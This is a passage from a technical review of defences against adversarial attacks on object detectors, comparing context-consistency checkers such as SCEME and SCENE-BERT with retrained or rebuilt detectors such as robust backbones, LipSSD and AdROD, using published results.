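Most of SCEME's advantage over feature squeezing remains when the gates are removed. Averaged over the twelve tests, feature squeezing scores 0.66, the version that uses only the region feature scores 0.92, and the full model scores 0.96. The gates add between 0.005 and 0.076, depending on the attack.

Without the gates, each auto-encoder checks whether a region's feature looks normal for its label. An attack has to change the feature to change the label, and the altered feature often doesn't closely resemble a clean example of the new category. This version is context-agnostic under the definitions used here.

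As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it uses some context implicitly through those wide receptive fields. Recent models depend on the other objects in a photograph as well as the background. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared COCO photographs of objects in typical company, such as a skateboard with a person, and in unusual company, such as a skateboard with a cat. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower when the company was unusual. They didn't test attacks, but their results make it likely that appearance features in newer models also contain information about the scene. The difference between SCEME's two versions therefore measures the value of adding explicit context to features that already contain some context.

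SCEME detects attacks better when Faster R-CNN proposes more regions for the attacked object. For digital miscategorisation attacks on VOC, its ROC-AUC rises from 0.830 with one to three proposals to 0.950 with nine to twelve. Li and colleagues attribute this to agreement between overlapping regions, which can be checked without knowing what belongs in a scene. Larger objects may also attract more proposals, and their size alone could make them easier to check.

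The evidence for relations between different objects is weaker. If these were essential, images with one object should be much harder than images with several. For digital miscategorisation, they are not:

| Objects in the image | ROC-AUC on VOC | ROC-AUC on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.952 |
| 6 | 0.912 | 0.965 |

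Li and colleagues interpret the dip and recovery as a trade-off in which crowded images contain smaller objects with fewer overlapping proposals, but enough neighbours can compensate. This is possible, but single-object images still have the highest scores on both datasets. Additional objects help more clearly against digital appearing attacks, where ROC-AUC on VOC rises from 0.829 with one object to 0.968 with six.

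Appearing attacks also test scene knowledge fairly directly. An invented object that overlaps a real one creates conflicting labels in almost the same place, while one on empty background can conflict only with the wider scene. For digital attacks on VOC, ROC-AUC is 0.924 when the overlap (intersection over union) is between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 0.748 when there is no overlap. For physical attacks it drops much less, from 0.994 to 0.939, perhaps because the stickers change the region's appearance more.

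### The stop-sign study

ROC-AUC can understate the value of the gates at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. The test on 1,000 altered stop signs, all of them COCO images that Faster R-CNN mislabelled, gives recall at fixed rates for each method:

| False positive rate | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region feature only | SCEME, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 52% | 67% |
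| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 5% | 3% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

The gates raise the share of altered signs that SCEME catches by only two percentage points at a false positive rate of 10%, but by 21 points at 0.1%, where it catches about 1.6 times as many as it does without them. This is the paper's best evidence that explicit context is worth the added complexity.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking 300 proposals per image would give a false alarm every three or four images, and the check would miss 46% of the altered signs. The actual number of false alarms might differ, because Li and colleagues measured the rate on regions from clean objects, whereas most proposals in a typical image are background.

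Feature squeezing performs worse here than random guessing, which would catch 10% of the signs at a false positive rate of 10%. That fits the suspicion that the attacks often failed to fool its separate classifier. A stop sign is distinctive, so a classifier that still recognised it might give more stable predictions for it than for an average clean object.

The study also could not test the usual example of a stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign, because COCO has no speed limit sign category. The wrong labels presumably came from the other categories with auto-encoders, such as "car" or "giraffe". A speed limit sign is much closer to a stop sign in appearance and surroundings than a giraffe is, since both are road signs on similar poles, so recall for that substitution could well be lower.

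### Later checks that use features

*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (2021) later applied a similar idea to systems that match photographs of the same person from different cameras. Its checker compares the query image with a set of support images, the support images with one another, and the results of several "expert" networks. "Context" here means these relations among images and models rather than the surrounding scene. Unlike SCEME, the checker trains on attacked examples, although its tests included attacks absent from its training.

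*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a more similar method, the graph contextual reasoning network (GCRN). It looks for objects that don't belong in a scene, such as an elephant in a living room. A detector finds the boxes, and a separate network, ResNet-50, computes a feature for each one. GCRN then predicts each object's label using the labels, positions and sizes of the objects around it. Another classifier predicts the label from the contents of the box alone. If the two sets of label probabilities differ greatly, the object is probably out of context.

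Acharya and colleagues tested GCRN on about 106,000 COCO images into which they had pasted misplaced objects. It achieved an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.589 without the part that models context explicitly. SCEME's gain was modest, which makes sense because an adversarial attack usually leaves traces in the region's own feature, while a pasted elephant still looks like an elephant. Explicit context might therefore matter more against an attacker who made the altered feature look normal for its false label.

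However, the pasted objects may have been recognisable for other reasons. Flagging low-confidence predictions gave an AUC of only 0.043. If this is the area under the ROC curve, flagging high-confidence predictions instead would have scored 0.957 without any information about the scene.

GCRN also shows that a context check can use visual features without reading them from the detector. It needs the detector's boxes and the image, so in principle it could work with any detector, but it requires running another large network. It would still need adapting to catch attacks. If an altered stop sign fooled the detector but not ResNet-50, both of GCRN's predictions could be "stop sign", and it would raise no alarm. To catch that attack, it would have to compare its context prediction with the detector's label.

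## How can context be checked from the detector's output alone?

A context check can work from only the list of labels the detector reports, with or without their rough positions, whereas GCRN needs both the photograph and the detector's boxes.

### Counting which labels occur together

The simplest check of this kind is a co-occurrence graph. Cai and colleagues count how often each pair of labels, i and j, appears together in the training images, and store the counts in a matrix G. Each label is a node in the graph, and an edge connects two labels if

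G(i, j) > η

where η is a threshold. A list of labels is consistent if every pair on it has an edge, which means that the labels form a fully connected subgraph.

Suppose that a training set of 10,000 images gives these counts (the numbers are invented), and that η is 0:

| Pair of labels | Images with both |
|---|---|
| person, crosswalk | 150 |
| person, stop sign | 60 |
| crosswalk, stop sign | 50 |
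| person, boat | 100 |
| boat, stop sign | 0 |

A list with person, crosswalk and stop sign passes because an edge connects every pair. If an attack changes "crosswalk" to "boat", the list fails because no edge connects boat and stop sign. The missing edge narrows the problem to two labels but doesn't show which is false.

With η at 0, every training image passes, because the graph contains all its pairs. But one odd photograph of a stop sign beside a harbour would make "boat" and "stop sign" compatible in every future image. Raising η to 5 would remove that edge, but it would also cause more false alarms for combinations that are real but rare.

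No threshold helps against hiding attacks. If every pair of labels in a list is connected in the graph, removing a label leaves the remaining pairs connected, so hiding an object can never make a consistent list fail. A list with one label has no pairs and passes automatically. The graph also ignores position, so a car in the sky passes the check just as a car on the road does.

Another weakness is that raw counts favour common labels. If half of all training images contain a person, "person" will have an edge to almost everything, and an attacker who relabels an object as a person will rarely be caught. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), to grade how well objects suit their backgrounds. For two labels, it is

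NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

where p(i, j) is the share of images containing both labels, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares containing each. The result is −1 if the labels never occur together, 0 if they do so as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 images contain a person and 200 contain a boat. Chance predicts 100 images with both, which is the count in the table, so the NPMI is 0. If 200 images contain a crosswalk and 100 a stop sign, chance predicts only two with both. The actual count is 50, which gives an NPMI of 0.61, although the raw count is half as large. Zlotnikov and colleagues wanted to measure how much detectors depend on context, but a checker could use the same formula.

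### Turning detections into sentences

Yin and colleagues use a language model, SCENE-BERT, instead of a table of counts. They first translate the detector's output into an artificial language in which each object is a word and each image is a sentence. A word combines the object's label with its rough position, given by the cell of a 3×3 grid that contains the centre of the object's box. The cells are numbered from 0 at the top left of the image to 8 at the bottom right.

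Their example is an image with an elephant, two cars and a truck. The coordinates are fractions of the image's width and height, measured from the top left corner. Multiplying each by 3 and rounding down gives the column and the row, and the cell number is 3 × row + column:

| Object | Centre (x, y) | Column | Row | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | (0.75, 0.62) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| First car | (0.89, 0.77) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
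| Second car | (0.53, 0.72) | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Truck | (0.75, 0.73) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The paper's table has the two cars' cells swapped, apparently by mistake. This doesn't affect the sentence, which lists the words in order of cell number: (5, elephant), (7, car), (8, car), (8, truck).

PASCAL VOC has 20 categories, so the vocabulary has 20 × 9 = 180 words. For COCO's 80 categories, it has 720. A 10×10 grid would need 8,000 words for COCO, and the model would have far fewer training examples of each. Yin and colleagues also wanted a coarse grid because an attack may shift an object's box slightly. A small shift can still change an object's word if its centre is near the edge of a cell, as with the elephant, whose centre is only about 5% of the image's height above the border with cell 8.

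Ordinary captions such as "man riding a horse" would describe the relations between objects in more detail. Yin and colleagues decided against them because captioning systems made too many mistakes on clean images.

### Predicting the missing word

SCENE-BERT is a six-layer model with the same design as RoBERTa, a version of the language model BERT. Training masks random words in a sentence and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts them well from the remaining words. The sentences come from the dataset's ground-truth labels, which are the boxes and names that human annotators gave the objects.

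To check a new image, the checker masks the first word and records the probability that the model gives to the word the detector actually reported. It then restores that word and moves on to the next. The image's consistency score is the lowest of these probabilities:

c = minᵢ f(tᵢ | all the other words)

Here, f is the model's confidence in the reported word tᵢ. The checker flags the image if c is below a threshold. Taking the minimum removes the need to know in advance which object the attacker has altered.

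The checker uses the probability of the reported word because several words may fit the same gap. When Yin and colleagues mask "(8, car)" in their example, the model's candidates for that cell are a car, an elephant and a truck. A rule that accepted only the top candidate would raise an alarm whenever the detector reported one of the others. A word missing from the candidate list scores 0.

Suppose that an attack makes the detector label the truck as a toaster. The probabilities might then change as follows (these numbers are also invented):

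| Masked object | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Car in cell 7 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Car in cell 8 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Truck, reported as a toaster after the attack | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Image score (lowest) | 0.20 | 0.001 |

A threshold of 0.05 would separate the two images. The false label also makes the elephant and the cars a little harder to predict, because "toaster" is now part of their context. An operator can see which object scored lowest, whereas a SCEME alarm doesn't identify the relation that caused it.

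Using the minimum score gives images with many objects more chances to fail. If 1% of correctly labelled objects scored below the threshold, independently of one another, about 2% of clean images with two objects would raise a false alarm, and about 8% of those with eight. Real scores aren't independent, but the threshold probably still suits some images better than others.

It is also unclear how much the language model improves on simply counting which labels occur together. A graph of pairs would accept three labels if each pair had occurred together, even if all three never had, while SCENE-BERT can use the whole list of labels. Yin and colleagues expected this kind of model to do particularly well on complicated scenes, but they did not compare it with a co-occurrence matrix.

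### When the attacked object is missing from the list

A hiding attack leaves no false label to mask, so SCENE-BERT can detect it only through its effect on the other objects. Suppose an attack hides the table in a photograph of a dining table, a cup and a fork. The table was good evidence for the cup and the fork, so their probabilities fall when it disappears. The image's score may then drop below the threshold, even though both remaining labels are correct.

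A missing object is weaker evidence of an attack than a wrong label, and how weak depends on how many objects are left. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, SCENE-BERT's ROC-AUC for hiding attacks was 0.74 on PASCAL VOC but only 0.55 on COCO, which is close to chance. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to COCO's larger number of objects per image. If one of eight objects disappears, the other seven are still consistent with one another. Crowded images give a context check the most relations to compare, but a missing object also affects the result least in those images.

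The check can't be applied when the detector reports only one object, because there are no others to provide context. This happens in very sparse images, for example when an attack hides one of two objects. PASCAL VOC didn't contain enough objects for Yin and colleagues to generate the 10,000 hiding attacks they had planned.

### What positions add

To find out whether the grid was useful, Yin and colleagues also ran a relaxed version of the check. It ignores position when it scores an object, so a car counts as a match wherever the model places it. The ROC-AUC values are for PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN:

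| Attack | Label and position | Label only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Hiding | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Appearing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Positions help against all three attacks, but this comparison doesn't measure their full value. The relaxed version still gives the model the positions of the other objects and only leaves them out of the final score. A model trained on labels alone would be a cleaner test, and it might do worse.

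The gain is largest for hiding attacks, possibly because hiding one object can leave the others in odd places. For example, a rider on a hidden horse is still a plausible person, but is higher in the picture than someone standing on the ground. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The words don't encode the size of a box, so SCENE-BERT would accept a giraffe no bigger than a cup if its centre were in a plausible cell. Size classes would be simple to add, but three of them would triple the vocabulary.

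### Why the detector needs no retraining, and what the check still assumes

SCENE-BERT needs only labels and boxes, which every detector outputs. Yin and colleagues paired it with pretrained versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and the two COCO detectors were trained on different selections of images. An operator can therefore replace one detector with the other without retraining the detector or the checker.

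The two detectors must use the same set of labels. Supporting an 81st category would mean adding nine words, one for each cell, and retraining SCENE-BERT.

The check also needs at least two objects in the image. Yin and colleagues left single-object images out of their experiments, so their results cover only images where the method can work. This exclusion matters more on PASCAL VOC than on COCO, whose images contain more objects. An operator would need another defence for single-object images.

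The published experiments all train SCENE-BERT on ground-truth labels, which assumes that a detector's output on clean images resembles those labels. But real detectors miss objects and confuse similar ones. SCENE-BERT's training data doesn't include these mistakes, so it can't distinguish a mistake that produces a strange combination of labels from an attack. Yin and colleagues mention that SCENE-BERT could instead be trained on a detector's output on clean images. This would need no human labels and would probably reduce false alarms, but SCENE-BERT would then learn patterns specific to one detector's output and might work less well with other detectors.

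Yin and colleagues tested only one method of generating attacks because SCENE-BERT doesn't use the pixels. Two attacks that produce the same list of objects will get the same score, but different attacks can produce very different lists. When Chen and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN without aiming for a particular false label, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, especially riders and motorcycles. A list with many false motorcycles is a different test from a list with one changed label, and the motorcycles may even make one another look plausible.

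An attack that changes a label to one that fits the scene equally well, such as "bus" to "car", evades SCENE-BERT regardless of how the attack is generated.

### Checks on the output since 2021

Nobody appears to have published a new check in 2025 or 2026 that catches attacks by comparing the objects a detector reports with one another. The direct evidence for this approach is therefore about five years old and comes from Faster R-CNN and YOLO. In principle, SCENE-BERT could be applied to the output of a current transformer-based detector that uses the same labels, but its accuracy would depend on what mistakes an attack causes in that detector.

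*AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks on vision sensors, still requires semantic consistency analysis to catch attacks that alter an image's context while keeping it realistic. But recent output checks mostly compare several sources of information about the same scene. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, describe four such mechanisms from GuardAI, an EU-funded project on protecting AI in vehicles and drones. They call this "Multi-X" context awareness, where X can be views, sensors, tasks or agents.

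The mechanism most relevant to a detector compares the detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation model. For each box, it finds the most common segmentation label inside the box and checks whether it matches the detector's label. The image's score is the share of boxes that match. Neither model needs retraining. Pikoulis and colleagues report that attacks often lower this score considerably, but they give no figures.

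The GuardAI check resembles the consistency score of Chen and colleagues, but as Pikoulis and colleagues describe it, it starts from the detector's boxes, so it can't detect objects that a hiding attack has left without a box. Suppose the segmentation model finds eight objects, and the detector correctly reports six and misses two. All six boxes match, so the GuardAI score is a perfect 1. The score used by Chen and colleagues also counts the two segmented objects that have no box, which lowers it to 0.86.

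Chen and colleagues also compared different pairs of models. Pairs with similar architectures did best, with a ROC-AUC of up to 99.9%, even though an attack on one model might be more likely to leave a very different model unharmed. The similar models agreed closely on clean images but not under attack.

Another GuardAI mechanism adds an infrared camera with its own detector. If an infrared box and a visible-light box overlap by at least 50%, the system keeps one of them, although the report contradicts itself about which. It keeps all boxes that have no partner. Under random noise, this gave a higher mAP than either camera alone, but lower precision (the share of reported objects that are real):

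| Input under random noise | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 60.2 | 59.8 | 20.3 |
| Infrared | 66.5 | 91.2 | 27.5 |
| Both | 51.8 | 93.3 | 28.4 |

Keeping every unpaired box helps recover hidden objects, but it also lets through any fake object that an attacker creates in either camera. Random noise is also a weak test. A patch optimised against both cameras at once suppressed detections from each camera and from the combined system.

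The other two mechanisms have little to do with a detector's output. One matches camera views to satellite images to correct a vehicle's estimated position, for example when someone fakes its satellite navigation signal. The other rates how well a group of agents understands an event, based partly on whether the agents agree. None of the four mechanisms checks whether the reported objects belong in the same scene, so under the narrower definition used here, all four are consistency checks, not context-aware defences.

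### Could a vision-language model do the checking?

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could in principle replace SCENE-BERT. Its general training already covers which things occur together, so the model wouldn't need a fixed vocabulary or training on one dataset's labels.

*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) is the closest precedent, although it doesn't study attacks. It used three large vision-language models to assess whether objects digitally inserted into photographs suited the scene, based on each object's location, its size and whether it could plausibly occur with the other objects. SCENE-BERT checks all of these except size. The dataset includes context labels only for the 73,929 images on which all three models agreed. But models can agree and still be wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise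 on ordinary photographs.

*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) gives a reason for caution about using such models to check context. Across groups of images that differed in depth, lighting and physical plausibility, people were right 80% to 87% of the time. GPT-5 Nano and six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 5% and 31%, and guessing would score about 8%. Larger models than these may do much better, and noticing a boat next to a stop sign may be easier than noticing a spatial error.

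*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a checker against attacks, but the checker protects the vision-language model itself rather than an object detector. It measures how strongly an image matches a collection of general text prompts, and a small classifier uses the pattern of responses to flag attacked images. The checker works on the whole image and doesn't need a list of detected objects.

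If a context check built this way gives the model the image, the perturbation that fooled the detector might affect the model too. If the model receives only the labels and boxes as text, the attacker can influence it only through the detector's output, as with SCENE-BERT. The model would then have a much larger vocabulary than SCENE-BERT, but no more information about the scene.

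## Which context-agnostic defences retrain or rebuild the detector?

Adversarial training, robust backbones, redesigned architectures and generated ensembles all change the detector's weights or structure without using scene context. Changing the detector can be worthwhile because a hardened detector may still find the stop sign under attack, while a checker such as SCENE-BERT can only report that something is wrong.

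### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image the attacker can make within the budget ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the detector, y contains the true boxes and labels, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker perturbs the image to maximise the loss (the inner problem), and the engineer trains f to minimise that maximum (the outer problem). Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates the solution with one or more gradient steps.

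A detector's loss has two parts, which *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes as L = L_cls + L_loc. The classification loss, L_cls, is high when the detector gives a low probability to the correct class for a box that matches a real object, or to "background" for a box that matches nothing. The localisation loss, L_loc, measures how far the matched boxes are from the true ones.

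Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made one of the first attempts to train a detector this way. They found that an attack on either the classification loss or the localisation loss damages both tasks, because both use the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often point in different directions. Suppose that raising one pixel value slightly would increase the classification loss by 0.5 and reduce the localisation loss by 0.3. An attack on the sum of the losses would raise the pixel value, because the total would increase by 0.2, even though this would make the boxes slightly more accurate.

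Zhang and Wang therefore attack the losses separately. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the classification loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Starting again from the images in step 1, do the same for the localisation loss.
4. Calculate the total loss for both versions of each image and keep the version with the higher loss.
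5. Adjust the detector's weights to reduce the total loss on the images kept.

Training then repeats this on the next batch, against the updated weights. Each step needs three gradient calculations instead of the usual one, and the whole detector must be trained this way.

### What the early results showed

To calculate mean average precision (mAP), an evaluator first marks each predicted box correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough, often with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. For each class, the evaluator then goes through the predictions from most to least confident and plots precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. COCO's stricter version also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

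Zhang and Wang trained SSD, a single-stage detector, on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8 (out of 255). These are the mAP scores at an overlap of 0.5:

| Attacks used in training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| On the total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| On classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
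| On localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| The worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The method raised accuracy under the classification attack from 1.5 to 29.1, but reduced accuracy on clean images by a third. The robustness extended to DAG and RAP, two published attacks that were not used in training. However, both had the same budget as the training attacks, and neither is a patch attack.

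Two later papers address the same conflict between losses. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) caps each loss so neither can dominate, and balances the classes in an image. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also generates two attacked images and keeps one. It reports that attacking the total loss works no better than attacking the classification loss alone.

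### A stronger test

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested several of these methods and concluded that they had given "a false sense of security". Earlier evaluations had used attacks in which each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget. Li, Chen and Hu used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which lets an attack adjust the perturbation more finely.

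RobustDet, proposed in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, did worst. It rebuilds the detector around a component that classifies images as clean or attacked, and the detector's convolution layers use different weights depending on the result. Another component is meant to reconstruct the clean image. The original paper reported an mAP of 41.5 under the classification attack. In the re-test, Li, Chen and Hu used the published code and weights and measured 0.7, less than the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. They found that this classifier worked only against large perturbation steps.

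Chen and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that RobustDet outperforms adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, though its scores on the two still differ by at least 20 points. They appear to have relied on the published scores. The re-test is better evidence because it ran the model under a stronger attack.

Adversarial training itself survived, but the elaborate versions lost their advantage. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and obtained these scores with a budget of 8:

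| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Class-aware method | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Attacks on the total loss, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Attacking the total loss did about as well as the two methods designed to avoid conflicting gradients. The gradients do conflict, but this may matter less than early results suggested.

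### Robust pre-trained backbones

The last row of the table comes from changing the backbone's initial training. Engineers normally take a backbone already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a very large image collection, and then train the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. Earlier defences used attacked images only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu start with a backbone whose ImageNet training also included attacked images.

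The second stage must preserve what the backbone has learned. When the robust backbone was trained at the full learning rate, the detector scored only 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under the classification attack. At a tenth of that rate, it scored 69.7 and 32.2. With the backbone frozen, it still scored 64.5 and 30.0, so most of the robustness seems to be in the backbone already.

This method needs a full retraining of the detector, but the extra computation can be small. Li, Chen and Hu reuse each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights, so the second stage takes about as much computation as standard training. Attacking every batch with ten separate steps produced almost the same scores and took roughly ten times as long. Training the robust backbone takes three to four times as long as training an ordinary one, although several robust backbones are available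 to download.

The method also works on other kinds of detector. On COCO, with a budget of 4, Li, Chen and Hu compared Faster R-CNN, the single-stage FCOS and DN-DETR, a descendant of DETR. Robust backbones raised their scores under the classification attack from about 18 to between 25 and 28. On clean images, the three scored 47 to 49, compared with 61 to 62 after standard training. With a more modern backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 55.4 on clean images and 32.4 under attack.

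The backbone mattered much more than the head (the layers that draw and label the boxes), so Li, Chen and Hu then redesigned the detectors with deeper backbones and smaller heads. This gave Faster R-CNN another point on both measures without slowing it down. Small objects remained a problem, which is discouraging for detecting distant road signs. On COCO's stricter measure, none of the three original detectors scored more than 7 on small objects under attack.

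All the attacks in these tests were small perturbations within the budget used in training. The results say little about larger budgets or patches.

### Limiting how far the output can move

An engineer can also build robustness into the architecture. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuilt SSD from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input. A network g is L-Lipschitz if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

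‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The norm here is the straight-line length of a list of numbers. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the whole network, because the constants multiply. A perturbation of length 2 can then move the output by at most 2. LipSSD has a looser limit because one of its pooling layers has a constant of 3, and the part that adjusts the boxes has no such limit.

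The constraint reduces accuracy because the detector also needs to respond to small differences between real objects. Lébé and colleagues control this trade-off with a single number, τ, in the classification loss:

L_τ = (1/τ) · CE(τ · g(x), y)

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. A larger τ gives a more accurate but less robust detector.

LipSSD doesn't need attacked images for training, so it isn't tied to a particular attack, but it works better when trained on them. On PASCAL VOC, Lébé and colleagues report that adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 mAP points higher on unseen attacks than ordinary SSD trained the same way. They also report improved robustness on two more specialised datasets, with clean accuracy largely preserved.

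The drawback is that LipSSD requires a new detector. Its constraints prevent it from starting with ordinary pre-trained weights, including those of the robust backbones available to download. The method also does not yet extend to transformer-based detectors, because there is no settled way to constrain their attention layers.

The limit also does little against a patch. Pixel values in LipSSD run from 0 to 1, and a 50×50 patch covers 7,500 of these values. If each changes by 0.5, the perturbation has a length of about 43, more than 20 times the length of 2 in Lébé and colleagues' illustration of an attack.

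### Adversarial training against patches

Training against patches follows the same principle, but usually with patches made beforehand. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv10. They then retrained the detector for 100 epochs on COCO, putting a patch on each person with 25% probability. A much higher probability could teach the detector that a patch is part of a person and cause false detections. They attacked the retrained detector with a new patch, retrained again, and continued for five rounds.

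Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, with AP for people on COCO's stricter measure dropping from 59 to 58 at most. This is probably because most people in the training images had no patch and the rest of each image was unaltered, whereas Zhang and Wang's training perturbed every image.

Robustness to new patches was much weaker. Plain grey squares, which only cover part of a person, reduced the detector's AP to 52. In the simplest version of the experiment, each round of training used only the newest patch. Across all pairings of detectors and patches, AP averaged about 42, 10 points lower than with grey squares, and was 36 in the worst case. Later patches lowered AP more on average than first-round patches, so retraining the detector had also led to stronger attacks.

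Detectors trained on only the newest patches tended to lose some of their resistance to earlier ones. Including all the previous patches helped, but Bayer and colleagues still concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough. Five rounds also require 500 epochs of training.

Some of the benefit may come from the detector learning to recognise partly covered objects. When Bayer and colleagues trained on patches from every round, AP with the grey squares rose from 52 to 54. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating more varied training patches, similarly reports large gains against both the training patches and random noise. It separately tests robustness by optimising a new attack against the retrained detector. This test is more important because a real attacker can print a new patch.

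### AdROD, a new set of detectors for every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates ten variations of a detector for each video frame and combines their results, without training on attacks. An attacker can't optimise a patch against those exact detectors, because they don't exist until the frame arrives.

The variations come from HyperNetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network. A standard version for a small YOLO would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector. Wu and colleagues reduce this to about 10 million by generating only a correction to the original weights:

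Θ′ = Θ + BA

If Θ is a layer with 512×512 weights, a full replacement needs 262,144 numbers. AdROD instead generates a 512×4 matrix B and a 4×512 matrix A, which together have 4,096 numbers, and multiplies them to get a 512×512 matrix.

Varying the weights alone wasn't enough, so AdROD also divides the image into blocks of 4×4 pixels and shuffles the pixels within each block. The random numbers that determine a detector's weights also determine its shuffle, so each detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way, and each receives a different version of the same patch. In a test with stop signs, the patch succeeded in 72.8% of images against the original detector. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, shuffling alone to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%.

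Accepting every object that any of the ten detectors reports produces many false detections, and it lowered mAP on clean COCO images from 56.2 to 42.4. Wu and colleagues noticed that a patch usually fails to hide an object from all ten detectors, so their objectness scores for that object vary widely, while an ordinary false detection tends to get similar scores. AdROD therefore keeps the confident predictions and, among the rest, only those whose scores vary most. It then adds the original detector's results, which brings clean mAP back to 54.1.

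That is no great improvement on adversarial training, which scored 53.9 in the same comparison. AdROD's advantage is that it covers more attacks. The table shows how often a patch made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace its target:

| Target and patch | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
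| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training works as well as AdROD on the kind of object it was trained to protect, but it gives almost no protection when the object is a person. AdROD was not trained on any of these attacks.

Training the HyperNetworks takes about ten hours on one GPU. AdROD is detector-coupled because its corrections fit only the original detector's layers, although that detector keeps its weights and still runs. Wu and colleagues had to build and train a separate version for Faster R-CNN. This version reduced attack success from 63.5% to about 9%, but it also lowered clean mAP from 25.2 to about 22.

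Running ten extra detectors cut speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4 on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. A second version, AdROD-II, runs only the original detector and an object tracker until a tracked object suddenly vanishes for three frames. It then generates detectors one at a time until one of them finds the object, averaging 13.9 frames a second under attack. It can protect an object only if the original detector has already detected it.

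### Correcting the error or raising an alarm

Wu and colleagues also simulated a car approaching a stop sign with a patch on it. The car started to brake once the detector had found the sign in at least three frames. With the continuous version of AdROD, the car never missed the stop at speeds up to 40 km/h. With AdROD-II, it rarely missed the stop, and only at the highest speed. With the undefended detector, missed stops became common as speed increased.

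A checker could not have produced this result by itself. If SCEME flagged the region where the sign should be, the alarm would indicate a problem there, but not the need to stop. The car would need another rule for alarms, such as slowing down or handing control to a driver, and would also follow that rule after every false alarm.

However, a hardened detector usually gives no warning when it fails. Even with a robust backbone, the Faster R-CNN in Li, Chen and Hu's test lost more than half of its accuracy under the classification attack, and its output would have looked like any other list of objects. In recordings from an independent vehicle security challenge, AdROD's two versions also failed to detect the sign properly in 22% to 35% of frames, compared with 72% to 76% without a defence. AdROD-II does issue a warning when it can't recover a tracked object.

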